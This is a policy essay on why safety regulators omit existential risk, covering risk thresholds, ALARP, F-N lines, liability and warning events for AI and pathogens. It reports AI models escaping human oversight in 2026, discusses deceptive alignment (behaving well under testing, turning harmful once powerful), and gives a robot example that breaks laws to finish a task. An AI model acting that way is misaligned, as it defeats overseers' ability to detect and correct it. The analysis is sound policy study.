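# Why safety regulators leave out existential risk from individuals and companies, and how their limits could be extended

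## What safety regulators do, and what counts as an existential risk

A safety regulator is a public body with legal power to set and enforce limits on dangerous activities. Most rich countries have separate regulators for nuclear power, aviation, medicines and several other fields. Their limits can be strict. Some agencies start to consider a hazard once it gives an exposed person a one-in-a-million chance of dying. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Hardly any regulator is responsible for checking whether a person or a company might be creating one.

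That looks odd, because a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, more than eight billion people, amounts to over eight thousand expected deaths, while the same chance of killing one person amounts to a millionth of a death. *Big bang, low bar* (2023) uses its title as a slogan for the principle that the bar for taking a risk seriously should fall as the potential damage grows. US agencies' documents show little sign of this principle. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reported that no public cost-benefit assessment of a regulation had tried to put a value on mitigating pandemics, controlling hostile AI or preventing bioterrorism.

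### How a safety regulator works

A regulator can do only what the law allows. Its mandate, meaning the purposes and powers the law gives it, nearly always covers one sector.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how politicians can change a regulator's mandate in either direction. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had to both promote and regulate nuclear technology. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* recounts that critics saw this as a built-in conflict of interest, and that in 1974 Congress split the agency and gave the regulatory half to the NRC. That separation has since weakened. Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement, and an executive order, as quoted by the NRC, then added that its mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". The NRC's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear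 Era* (2026) accordingly lists enabling the deployment of nuclear power among the agency's purposes.

The NRC divides its work into five parts. It writes regulations and guidance. It licenses people to run reactors or handle radioactive material, and they must have a licence before they start. It oversees licence holders by inspecting sites, assessing performance, investigating allegations, responding to incidents and taking enforcement action against operators who break the rules. It studies what has gone wrong at working plants, so that a fault at one site can change the requirements at others. It supports this work with research, risk assessment and hearings at which affected people can object.

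Licensing is the strongest of these powers because applicants must make a convincing case that an activity is safe before starting it, whereas a regulator without licensing powers has to show that the activity is dangerous before stopping it. *Taking control* (2023), a set of proposals on extinction risk from AI, describes putting the burden of proof on applicants as standard practice in high-risk sectors and calls for the same treatment of companies that build the most advanced AI systems.

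All these powers apply only within a regulator's sector. The NRC can refuse to license a reactor, but it has no authority over a company that trains AI models. The OECD's *The Governance of Regulators* refers to the social, environmental and economic outcomes for which a regulator is responsible; if no law assigns an outcome to a regulator, no regulator is responsible for it. Kira Matus, writing for the LSE in 2014, thought existential risks were especially likely to fall into gaps between agencies' responsibilities, because regulators tend to be narrow and independent of one another, while an existential risk can spread from one system to the next. For example, a financial collapse can leave too little money for environmental protection. Her argument fits cascading failures better than it fits a single pathogen from a single laboratory, which one regulator could in principle oversee.

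### Rules before harm, liability after it

Licences and inspections apply before anyone gets hurt. The law's other main tool is liability, which applies after an injury, when the injured person sues and a court makes whoever caused it pay. One advantage of liability is that no official has to foresee the accident or write a rule against it. Another is that a company that expects to pay for its accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it knows its own operations better than any inspector could.

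Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent accidents that would do more damage than its assets could cover. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $10 million, a thousandth of the expected harm to others. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Liability fails completely in the case of extinction, because no plaintiff, court or defendant would be left.

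Compulsory insurance can narrow the difference. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examined insurance for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and found that existing policies fall far short of covering a catastrophe because of their payment limits and exclusions. It proposes requiring a few leading developers to carry a very large amount of cover for a short list of specific catastrophic harms. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owns, since it would still be carrying its own risk. Such a scheme might well work for disasters that most people survive, since they could still make claims.

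*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that liability is the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risk to the public, because every other major industry that poses such a risk has a regulator with real powers. This seems right for existential risk. But detailed rules written in advance could still be bad, since whoever writes them must know what to forbid. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors starting with compulsory transparency, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

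Legislators can address liability and catastrophic risk at the same time. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported in October 2026 that Democrats in Congress had published two proposals on the same day. One would make it easier to sue AI developers, and the other was a framework for dealing with "catastrophic" AI risks.

### How large is a catastrophe?

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, but writers on the subject disagree widely about how large the harm must be.

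A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress has one of the lowest thresholds. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), it would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a summary of the 2008 essay collection that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited, counts an event that kills 10 million people as a global catastrophe but not one that kills 10,000, and sets no cut-off in between. Phillips-Robins sets the threshold at threats that could kill at least tens of millions, which Covid-19 only just meets, with an estimated 22 million deaths when he wrote.

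So a ferry sinking could do enough harm to meet the draft bill's test, while an event would have to be 200,000 times as deadly to reach the threshold used in the academic literature. The death of everyone alive would be several hundred times larger still. A politician who promises a law on catastrophic AI risk has therefore said little until they specify how many deaths count as catastrophic.

People disagree about what counts as an existential risk. The U.S. Code defines it narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and uses a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. Many academics also include outcomes that some people would survive but that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *Democratising Risk*, Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to definitions based on the loss of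 future value, because someone has to decide what the future was worth, and the field then inherits that person's values. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider only extinction for a related reason: it is fairly concrete, and nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad.

A legislature can apply the narrow definition without a theory of what makes a future good. However, the definition excludes both a permanent worldwide tyranny and a future in which a few scattered survivors have no hope of recovery.

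Phillips-Robins treats catastrophic and existential risks together, arguing that the same policies guard against both and that often "only the numbers are different". This is reasonable advice for officials deciding which dangers to study, but less helpful for those setting a limit, because a limit consists largely of numbers. People should not accept eight billion deaths at a probability they might accept for an accident with 50 casualties.

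The definitions in the U.S. Code come from a 2022 statute that directs the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess global catastrophic risk and report to Congress every ten years. They must consult a long list of officials, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the US Geological Survey. The list names the Environmental Protection Agency but not the NRC, which could be included only under a final entry for other stakeholders. The department has since published its first assessment, as Pielke describes in *Global Existential Risks*. The duty to assess and report does not restrict what a person or company may do.

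### Why individuals and companies now matter

Natural causes are unlikely to drive humanity extinct in the coming century. Critch and Krueger estimate the chance using a rule of thumb from Laplace: if an event has never happened in *n* trials, the chance of it happening on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Humanity has gone 100 centuries without a natural extinction, so the chance for the coming century is about 1%, which they regard as an upper bound from a naive method. Counting the roughly 3,000 centuries for which *Homo sapiens* has existed lowers it to about 0.03%. They conclude that if humanity does go extinct within a hundred years, human activity will very probably be the cause.

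For most of the nuclear age, the people who could cause an existential catastrophe were heads of government. Safety regulators had no authority over a decision to go to war, and it would have been strange to expect them to. *Who shapes global risk* says that very few groups have the power to influence such events. It draws on two 2018 works by the philosopher Torres that tried to list every kind of agent, including individuals, who could destroy the world on purpose or by accident.

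Two technologies, engineered pathogens and advanced AI, have made that list a practical matter for regulators. A small laboratory team could make a virus deadlier or more contagious than its natural relatives and then release it, deliberately or through a leak. A handful of companies are building AI systems that might one day act against their makers' wishes without anyone being able to stop them.

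People disagree about how seriously to take existential risk from AI, and opinion has shifted quickly. In 2020 Critch and Krueger, who were worried about future systems, said that the AI of the day posed no existential risk. In September 2026, after a summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations told Senate leaders that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). These groups are campaigners, and they claimed only that existential risk is plausible. Matus's warning in the LSE article that calculations about existential risk are "highly speculative" still applies to any precise probability, high or low.

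A company that takes a small chance of destroying everything keeps the profit if things go well but bears only a tiny part of the loss if they go badly. Critch and Krueger observe that a state, company or other group may likewise accept some existential risk on everyone's behalf to advance a political goal it thinks important. They suggest giving a second group a share in the decision so that both groups look out for public safety, although they concede that when responsibility is shared, nobody may take it.

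The smaller-harm argument is an old and respectable reason for leaving existential risk out of regulators' mandates. It holds that a dangerous activity will injure a few people before it can kill everyone, and that rules against small harms will stop it at that stage. The argument depends on the small harms coming first and on someone acting when they do.

### Missing, binding on nobody, or beyond checking

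Where the smaller-harm argument fails, a limit on existential risk can be missing in three different ways, and each needs a different fix.

There may be no limit on a risk at all. For example, no US federal statute limits how much risk of killing everyone a company may take. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and Congress has passed none of them.

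A limit may also exist without any person or company having a legal duty to keep to it. Promises by AI companies are an example, and ARI and its co-signatories complained that such commitments reach only as far as the companies allow. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies over regulation of them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House can apply considerable pressure without a statute, but the next administration can drop it immediately. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and put duties into law, though the AEI describes these as duties of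 transparency, safety planning and incident reporting.

A limit may also exist and bind a named company, but be impossible to check. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The aim is sensible, but two honest inspectors could reach opposite answers about the same model. Sometimes the obstacle is staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a federal body must evaluate each frontier model before release. The evaluator cannot block the model, and if it misses its deadline the developer may go ahead anyway, so the check depends on having enough people to carry it out. More staff would solve that problem, but they would not make it possible to check a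 rule that a company must keep its yearly chance of causing human extinction below one in a billion, because nobody, including the company, yet has an accepted way to measure that chance.

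## How numerical safety limits work, and where their scale ends

Regulators in older industries have limited the probability of death for decades. They set limits on both individual risk and societal risk. Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that an activity kills a particular exposed person. Societal risk is the yearly chance that a single accident kills at least a given number of people. A chemical plant can pose a small risk to each of its neighbours even if an accident there could kill hundreds of them at once, so several countries check both risks.

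### The risk to one person

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sorts individual risks into three bands. In ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for a member of the public. For workers, who earn their living from the plant, the limit is 1 in 1,000. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for either group, and inspectors should not ask for improvements if the estimate is credible. Risks in between are tolerable if the operator reduces them as far as is reasonably practicable.

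The bands date from *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, published in 1988 and revised in 1992. By "tolerating" a risk, HSE meant living with it for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it, and wanting it reduced further when possible. HSE distinguished this from "accepting" a risk, which means being content to take it more or less as it is.

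Engineers estimate individual risk by multiplying the yearly probability of an accident by the probability that the accident would kill a person at a given spot. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, writes this as IR = P_f × P_d|f. If a plant has a serious accident once in 10,000 years, and the accident would kill one in ten people at the fence, the risk at the fence is 1 in 100,000 a year.

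The probability of the accident is usually the harder part. In a simplified example from HSE, a reactor's main water pumps fail once in 100 years, and its shutdown system fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed. The chance of both failing together is then 1 in 10 million a year, but only if the failures are independent. If a single power cut could disable both systems, the true figure would be much higher, so assessors ask for backups that work in different ways. HSE also warned against taking the results literally. A calculated chance of 1 in a million means something like "a hundred times less likely than dying in a car accident this year". HSE thought in 1992 that nobody could justify claiming a failure rate better than about 1 in 10,000 demands for the software in reactor safety systems, because there were far too many possible inputs to test.

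Other regulators use different units. In US aviation, a failure that would bring down an airliner should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often use a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of cancer as the point at which a chemical starts to matter. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives limits for American nuclear plants, per reactor-year, of 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactive material.

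Comparing these numbers requires converting them to annual risks. One in a million over a 70-year life is about 1 in 70 million a year, so the American trigger for chemicals is about 70 times lower than the British "broadly acceptable" level, though it applies to the risk of getting cancer, not of dying. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, one in a billion per flight hour is about 1 in 330,000 a year for a single type of failure.

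Countries set different limits even when they measure risk in the same unit. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), written for the EU's maritime safety agency, compares limits in transport, nuclear power, chemicals and healthcare. For people living near chemical plants, the highest permitted risk of death was 1 in 10,000 a year in Britain, 1 in 100,000 in Flanders and Hong Kong, and 1 in a million in the Netherlands. By TU Delft's figures, constant exposure at the Dutch limit would shorten an average life by about a day, and at the British limit by 117 days. The comparison is slightly unfair to Britain, because British law requires operators to keep reducing risk after they have met the limit.

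### As low as reasonably practicable

That obligation comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators call the duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". An employer must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a nuclear plant exposes each of 200 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death, and a new barrier would halve that risk for 30 years. The barrier would prevent 200 × 30 × 1/40,000 = 0.15 deaths on average. Spouge and Skjong list £1.7 million as the value that the British nuclear industry placed on preventing one death, which makes the barrier worth about £255,000. If the barrier cost £300,000, an ordinary benefit-cost test would reject it, but under ALARP the operator would have to build it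 because the cost is not grossly more than the benefit. The operator could refuse if the barrier cost £30 million, which is grossly more.

How much an operator must do to reduce a risk depends on where the risk lies between the two limits. Just below the upper limit, HSE expects operators to keep spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, while near the lower limit it may not be worth spending anything. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites that handle dangerous chemicals, adds that the judgment should account for large numbers of people dying at once. Britain has extended the same approach to rocket launches. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator*, an applicant with a risk in the tolerable band must show that reducing it further would not be reasonably practicable.

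A plant that exceeds the upper limit does not automatically close. ONR expects the operator of an old plant to show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term, and to have a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant or restricting what it does.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

An individual limit does not depend on how many people share the risk. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand such cars would cause one death in a century. Ten million would cause 100 deaths a year, although each car would be just as safe.

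For single accidents with many victims, regulators often use an F-N limit line. It gives the highest yearly frequency, F, that they will allow for accidents killing N or more people:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the base point, the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α is the slope and sets how fast the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. An accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer if α is 1 and a hundred times rarer if α is 2, so the higher value builds in an aversion to large disasters.

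Britain has a single anchor point rather than an official line. HSE proposed this point as a basic limit of tolerability, under which an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years (O'Donnell 2009, *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*). A line of slope 1 through that point has C = 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01. The Dutch line for hazardous installations has C = 0.001 and a slope of 2.

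| Deaths in one accident | Line through the UK anchor (C = 0.01, α = 1) | Dutch line (C = 0.001, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years |
| 1,000 or more | once in 100,000 years | once in a billion years |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter at 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter at 1,000. Its lower base point accounts for a factor of ten in both cases, and its steeper slope accounts for the rest, which grows with the number of deaths.

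Research has weakened the case for a steep slope. HSE argued in its 1988 document that people take one large accident more seriously than the same number of deaths in separate accidents, partly because a large accident also causes disruption and raises questions about who was responsible. But O'Donnell, who worked at HSE, reported that a literature review had found little evidence that the public is averse to multiple deaths as such. People's reactions depended more on dread, blame and what an accident suggested about future dangers. A second study for HSE concluded that the numerical estimate of risk should not give large accidents extra weight. Spouge and Skjong cite surveys with similar findings.

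Jongejan (2008), in *How safe is safe enough?*, mentions a better argument for a steep slope: larger accidents do increasing damage to a community's ability to function. This hardly matters for a train crash, but it would matter a great deal for a disaster that destroyed hospitals, government and food supplies together. Surveys about ordinary accidents would not settle whether the slope should be steep for such disasters.

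A regulator can also add cut-offs to a line. A horizontal cut-off caps the frequency of accidents of any size, and a vertical one caps their size, however rare they are. Hong Kong's line for hazardous plants has C = 0.001 and a slope of 1, and Spouge and Skjong give its range as 1 to 1,000 deaths. At 1,000 deaths, the line allows one accident in a million years. If the range ends in a vertical cut-off, a plant that could kill 1,001 people fails the test even if the accident would happen only once in a trillion years. If the line merely stops there, it sets no limit on larger accidents. A vertical cut-off is hard to apply literally, since no operator can prove that the chance of an accident is zero. The Dutch line has neither cut-off.

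ONR's test for nuclear sites is simpler. The total chance of accidents that kill 100 or more people, including those who die later of cancer, should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors need not seek further reductions once it is below 1 in 10 million. At 100 deaths, the 1 in 100,000 limit is ten times stricter than the line through the UK anchor. But the test puts all accidents above 100 deaths in the same category, so the permitted frequency would be no lower for one that killed a million people. Under a separate ONR principle, operators should show that a sequence of events leading to a large or early release of radiation is either physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

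F-N lines can also produce perverse results. Jongejan notes that a company may be able to meet the limit by splitting a large site into smaller legal entities, each with its own allowance. Dutch rules discouraged this by counting the new entities as one another's neighbours, until the government dropped that provision in 2004.

A second problem is that a plant can fail the test even though its operator has eliminated the worst accident. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident killing 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one killing 100 (the figures come from one of Jongejan's examples). On average it kills 0.11 people a year, and the regulator has drawn its line so that the plant just passes. The operator then rules out the larger accident completely, but this raises the chance of the smaller one from 1% to 1.05%. Average deaths fall to 0.105 a year, yet the plant now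 fails, because the frequency of accidents killing 10 or more people has risen from 1.01% to 1.05%. A regulator mainly worried about the largest disaster would not want to punish that operator.

### Which limits bind in law

Few of these numbers are legally binding. ONR states that its risk framework "has no legal status" and that operators may choose their own measures of risk. A British nuclear operator must still hold a licence, satisfy the ALARP duty and keep each person's radiation dose within fixed statutory limits, but the law sets no numerical limit on how often an accident may kill 100 people.

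Societal limits are even weaker. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its policy is not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, although operators should make cheap improvements voluntarily. O'Donnell reported that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the anchor of 50 casualties once in 5,000 years. Under HSE's policy, that alone would not be enough to bring enforcement.

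TU Delft describes the Dutch line as a reference for the authorities, who may permit a plant above it if they give reasons. The authorities must also justify the risk from a plant below it. The Dutch limit on individual risk is firmer and is set at 1 in a million a year for new developments near houses and schools.

There are good reasons to apply these limits flexibly. When the Dutch authorities tried applying their line for industrial plants to Schiphol airport, the airport exceeded it by a wide margin. Spouge and Skjong concluded that the line did not suit airports, which bring different benefits, rather than that Schiphol was unacceptable. A single line for all ships would likewise be too strict for large ones and too lenient for small ones, and might lead owners to replace one large ship with several small ones that kill more people in total. Spouge and Skjong recommend using societal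 limits as guidelines that show where to look for improvements. This is sensible for ferries, because a regulator can learn from an accident and tighten the rules, but it would be a poor way to limit the risk of a disaster that can happen only once.

### Where the numbers come from

Many of the figures are based on risks people already tolerate. In an influential 1969 article, the American nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr linked the death rates of different activities to the characteristics of their hazards. His approach, which became known as revealed preference, treats the risks society has long lived with as evidence of what it finds acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote Starr's proposed upper bound for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year, which he chose to match the normal risks of daily life. Starr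 also thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies do both, since nobody has yet agreed on a tolerable level of risk for AI.

Dutch engineers later turned the idea into a formula. They started with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, roughly a young man's chance of dying in traffic, and multiplied it by a "policy factor" for how voluntary and beneficial an activity is. In TU Delft's account, the factor is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving, 0.1 for living behind a dike and 0.01 for living beside a factory. The last factor gives the Dutch limit of 1 in a million a year.

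Applying the same method to floods shows why a country might also want a societal limit. The factor of 0.1 allows an individual risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. If one in ten people exposed to a flood would die, the dike may fail once in 10,000 years, however many people live behind it. TU Delft's illustrative societal limit for the same dike is 0.11/N², where N is the number of deaths, so a flood that would kill 1,000 people may occur only about once in 9 million years.

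Revealed preference assumes that the risks people bear are the risks they ought to bear. Jongejan calls this assumption controversial but thinks it is useful for spotting unusually dangerous activities. In one of his examples, a poor man drives an old, unsafe car to work because he has no other way to get there. A regulator can learn very little from his driving about how safe cars should be, because he drives the car out of need for the job.

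The British figures were developed more publicly. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE published them in 1988, followed by all the comments it received. A second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely before HSE revised it.

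HSE explained its figures by comparing them with familiar dangers. Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend carries a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100. The most dangerous jobs in industries such as mining carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000, the same as the upper limit for workers. The risk from traffic is about 1 in 10,000, which matches the upper limit for the public. The risk from gas fires and explosions at home is about 1 in a million, which matches the lower limit, and the risk from lightning is about 1 in 10 million. HSE insisted that the people who bear a risk, advised by experts, should have the final say on whether it is tolerable.

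Accidents have also prompted new rules. Behrens and Özcan note that the US introduced safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. Spouge and Skjong describe most risk limits as products of expert judgment and political compromise, with elements that can look arbitrary. Political changes can also change the figures. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) presents the current revision partly as a response to a government taskforce that wanted tolerable risk reconsidered. The draft keeps the old boundaries for individual risk, and the final version was expected in December 2026, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

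### Why the charts stop at thousands of deaths

The formula for an F-N line works for any number of deaths, up to everyone alive, but in practice the scale usually ends much earlier. Spouge and Skjong list ranges ending at 1,000 deaths for chemical plants in Flanders and Hong Kong and for road tunnels in Germany and the Czech Republic. They also reproduce a British chart for the transport of dangerous goods that runs to 10,000.

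The charts probably end where they do because they did not need to go further. A tunnel or a ship holds only so many people, and a chemical plant can poison only those within reach. The worst accident in post-war Western Europe that HSE knew of in 1992 was the overtopping of an Italian dam in 1963, which killed more than 2,000 people. TU Delft gives an estimate of 3,000 deaths for the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal, in India.

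The methods behind the numbers also stop working beyond that range. Revealed preference needs a record of accidents that a society suffered and then accepted. No such record exists for accidents that kill a billion people, and none could ever exist for extinction. Comparisons with lightning and traffic do not help either, because they concern the chance that one person dies while everyone else carries on. Estimates also become more uncertain for accidents with many deaths, which O'Donnell lists as a drawback of measures that give those accidents extra weight.

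Some of the reasoning also assumes that most of society will survive. In 1991 a British advisory committee on dangerous substances proposed a maximum societal risk for any identifiable local community, such as a port. It saw no fundamental limit for the country as a whole, provided that the benefits were large and the risks did not fall too heavily on particular people or places. This trade-off makes sense when the rest of the country is still there to enjoy the benefits and help the survivors.

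When HSE considered what a nuclear plant should be able to withstand, it thought it unreasonable to require protection against every conceivable natural event, such as the impact of a large meteorite, because such an event would cause widespread danger whether or not the plant was there. This is a fair reason not to make a power company plan for meteorites, but it doesn't justify exempting a company or laboratory whose own work would cause the disaster.

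## Why limits on small harms usually stop large ones, and when they do not

A regulator could reply that no company has such an exemption, because anything that can kill everyone can also kill one person, and regulators already limit the risk to one person. This is the core of the smaller-harm argument. No author appears to set out the whole argument, so any full version is a reconstruction.

People writing about AI have stated parts of this argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that an AI system would have to prove reliable "in less critical contexts" long before anyone let it make important decisions. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* refers to "multiple natural checkpoints" where researchers can lower the risk of extinction by working on more pressing problems. In *What failure looks like is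 not an existential risk*, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong is fairly confident that people will notice a dangerous use of AI and ban it well before a catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* similarly recommends starting with failures that people can already observe and extending the rules to unknown dangers later.

The strongest case for relying on limits on small harms has three parts. First, a limit on the risk to each person also limits the risk to everyone together. Second, small accidents usually come before large ones, and people tighten the rules after the small ones. Third, until recently no person or company could cause an existential disaster, so regulators lost nothing by leaving that risk out.

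### What an individual limit already forbids

Suppose an activity has a yearly chance *p* of killing everyone. Each person's yearly risk of dying that way is then also *p*. A limit of 1 in a million on individual yearly risk therefore forbids any *p* above that level, even if the regulator who set the limit never thought about extinction.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reports that many regulators use that figure, possibly because most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. The Netherlands uses it, but Britain's limit for the public is 100 times higher.

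A limit on each person's risk of death is stricter for extinction than for most other hazards. If some of the people exposed to a plant accident would survive it, the accident's probability can be higher than the limit. Extinction would kill everyone exposed, so its probability must itself stay within the limit. A company that estimated its own yearly chance of causing extinction at 1% would exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of 10,000 and the British limit by a factor of 100. If either limit applied to the company, stopping it would not require a statute that mentions extinction.

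A limit of 1 in a million a year still permits 8,200 expected deaths a year from a single activity that endangers all 8.2 billion people. A factory that exposes 1,000 neighbours to the same individual risk also meets the limit, but it accounts for one expected death in 1,000 years. At the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected toll of the global activity would be 820,000 deaths a year, and the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%. At 1 in a million, the chance over a century is still 1 in 10,000, about a third of Critch and Krueger's lower estimate for all natural causes combined. The chance grows with every further company that runs the same risk.

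These expected deaths would not show up in statistics, because in almost every year nobody would die. After *n* years without an event, a regulator can be 95% confident only that the yearly chance is below about 3/*n*, so it would take about three million years without an event to confirm that the risk is below 1 in a million a year. Nuclear engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of a reactor's parts, but nobody can yet do the same for a future AI system or an organism that does not exist.

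Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that forecasters of AI risk have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to calculate from. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers with the example of Covid-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. One extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while the other thought the very bad outcomes unlikely, even if its members could not say exactly why. The AI Futures Project concedes that some scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but argues that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as if it were certainly absent.

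That seems right, but a regulator cannot get a value for *p* from it. With so little evidence on either side, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof, and a licensing system puts it on the company.

### How warning events work

A warning event is a smaller accident or near miss that reveals a hazard before the worst outcome occurs. Investigators find the cause, and the regulator changes the rules for the whole industry. If this happens often enough, nobody needs to calculate the chance of the worst accident, because the rules will have removed its causes one by one.

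Ocean liners went through this process slowly. In 1873 the *Atlantic* struck rocks off Nova Scotia and about 500 people died. In April 1912 the *Titanic* sank and about 1,500 died. British rules at the time set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage, but the scale ended at 10,000 tons. The *Titanic* was more than four times that size, so it complied with the rules with lifeboat places for only about half of the people on board. In January 1914 governments signed the first international convention on safety at sea, which required lifeboat places for everyone on board.

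The 39 years between the two wrecks are a problem for the argument. According to a reader who had lectured on the *Titanic* and commented on an article by Gardner, owners had spent sixty years removing safety features one at a time to save money, and several disasters had already shown that a loss like the *Titanic* was possible. The reader thought the *Atlantic* was "just not big enough" to change anything. The *Titanic* stayed on the front pages for weeks, partly because celebrities died, and new regulations soon followed. One reader's comment is weak evidence about sixty years of ship design, but it fits the dates. The rules could still be changed after such a long delay because even the worst wreck left plenty of people alive to change them.

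How much protection warnings give depends on how many of them there are and how well people respond. Let *k* be the number of small accidents for each catastrophe, and let *r* be the chance that any one small accident leads people to remove the hazard. If accidents happen at random, and the activity continues until either the catastrophe or an effective response, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

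1 / (1 + *rk*)

If there are 1,000 small accidents per catastrophe, and each small accident has a one in ten chance of prompting an effective response, the catastrophe comes before any such response about 1% of the time. With ten small accidents per catastrophe, it comes first half the time, and with none, it always does. The formula makes regulators look more effective than they are, because it assumes that they act at once.

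Some industries respond to harm much better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares transport with social media. After a crash, people can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that accidents at nuclear power stations mostly hurt people nearby, yet in many countries the backlash held back the whole industry.

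They expect AI to follow the same pattern. In one of their examples, someone asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. A robot that took the request too literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. An AI system with the same flaw would therefore be stopped before it could threaten anyone's survival.

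This argument is persuasive for a system that makes its mistakes openly, but less so for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well under testing and turns harmful only after it has gained enough power. Such a system might cause no small accidents, so *k* would be close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help detect deception. The AI Futures Project thinks such control methods suit AI that is close to human ability, but doubts they would work against systems far beyond it.

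The two sides also disagree about how cautiously people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor rely partly on the slow uptake of complex models in hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Such use undermines the idea that every system must pass a series of low-stakes tests. But hasty adoption should produce more small accidents, which would support the argument that limits on small harms prevent large ones if regulators had time to respond.

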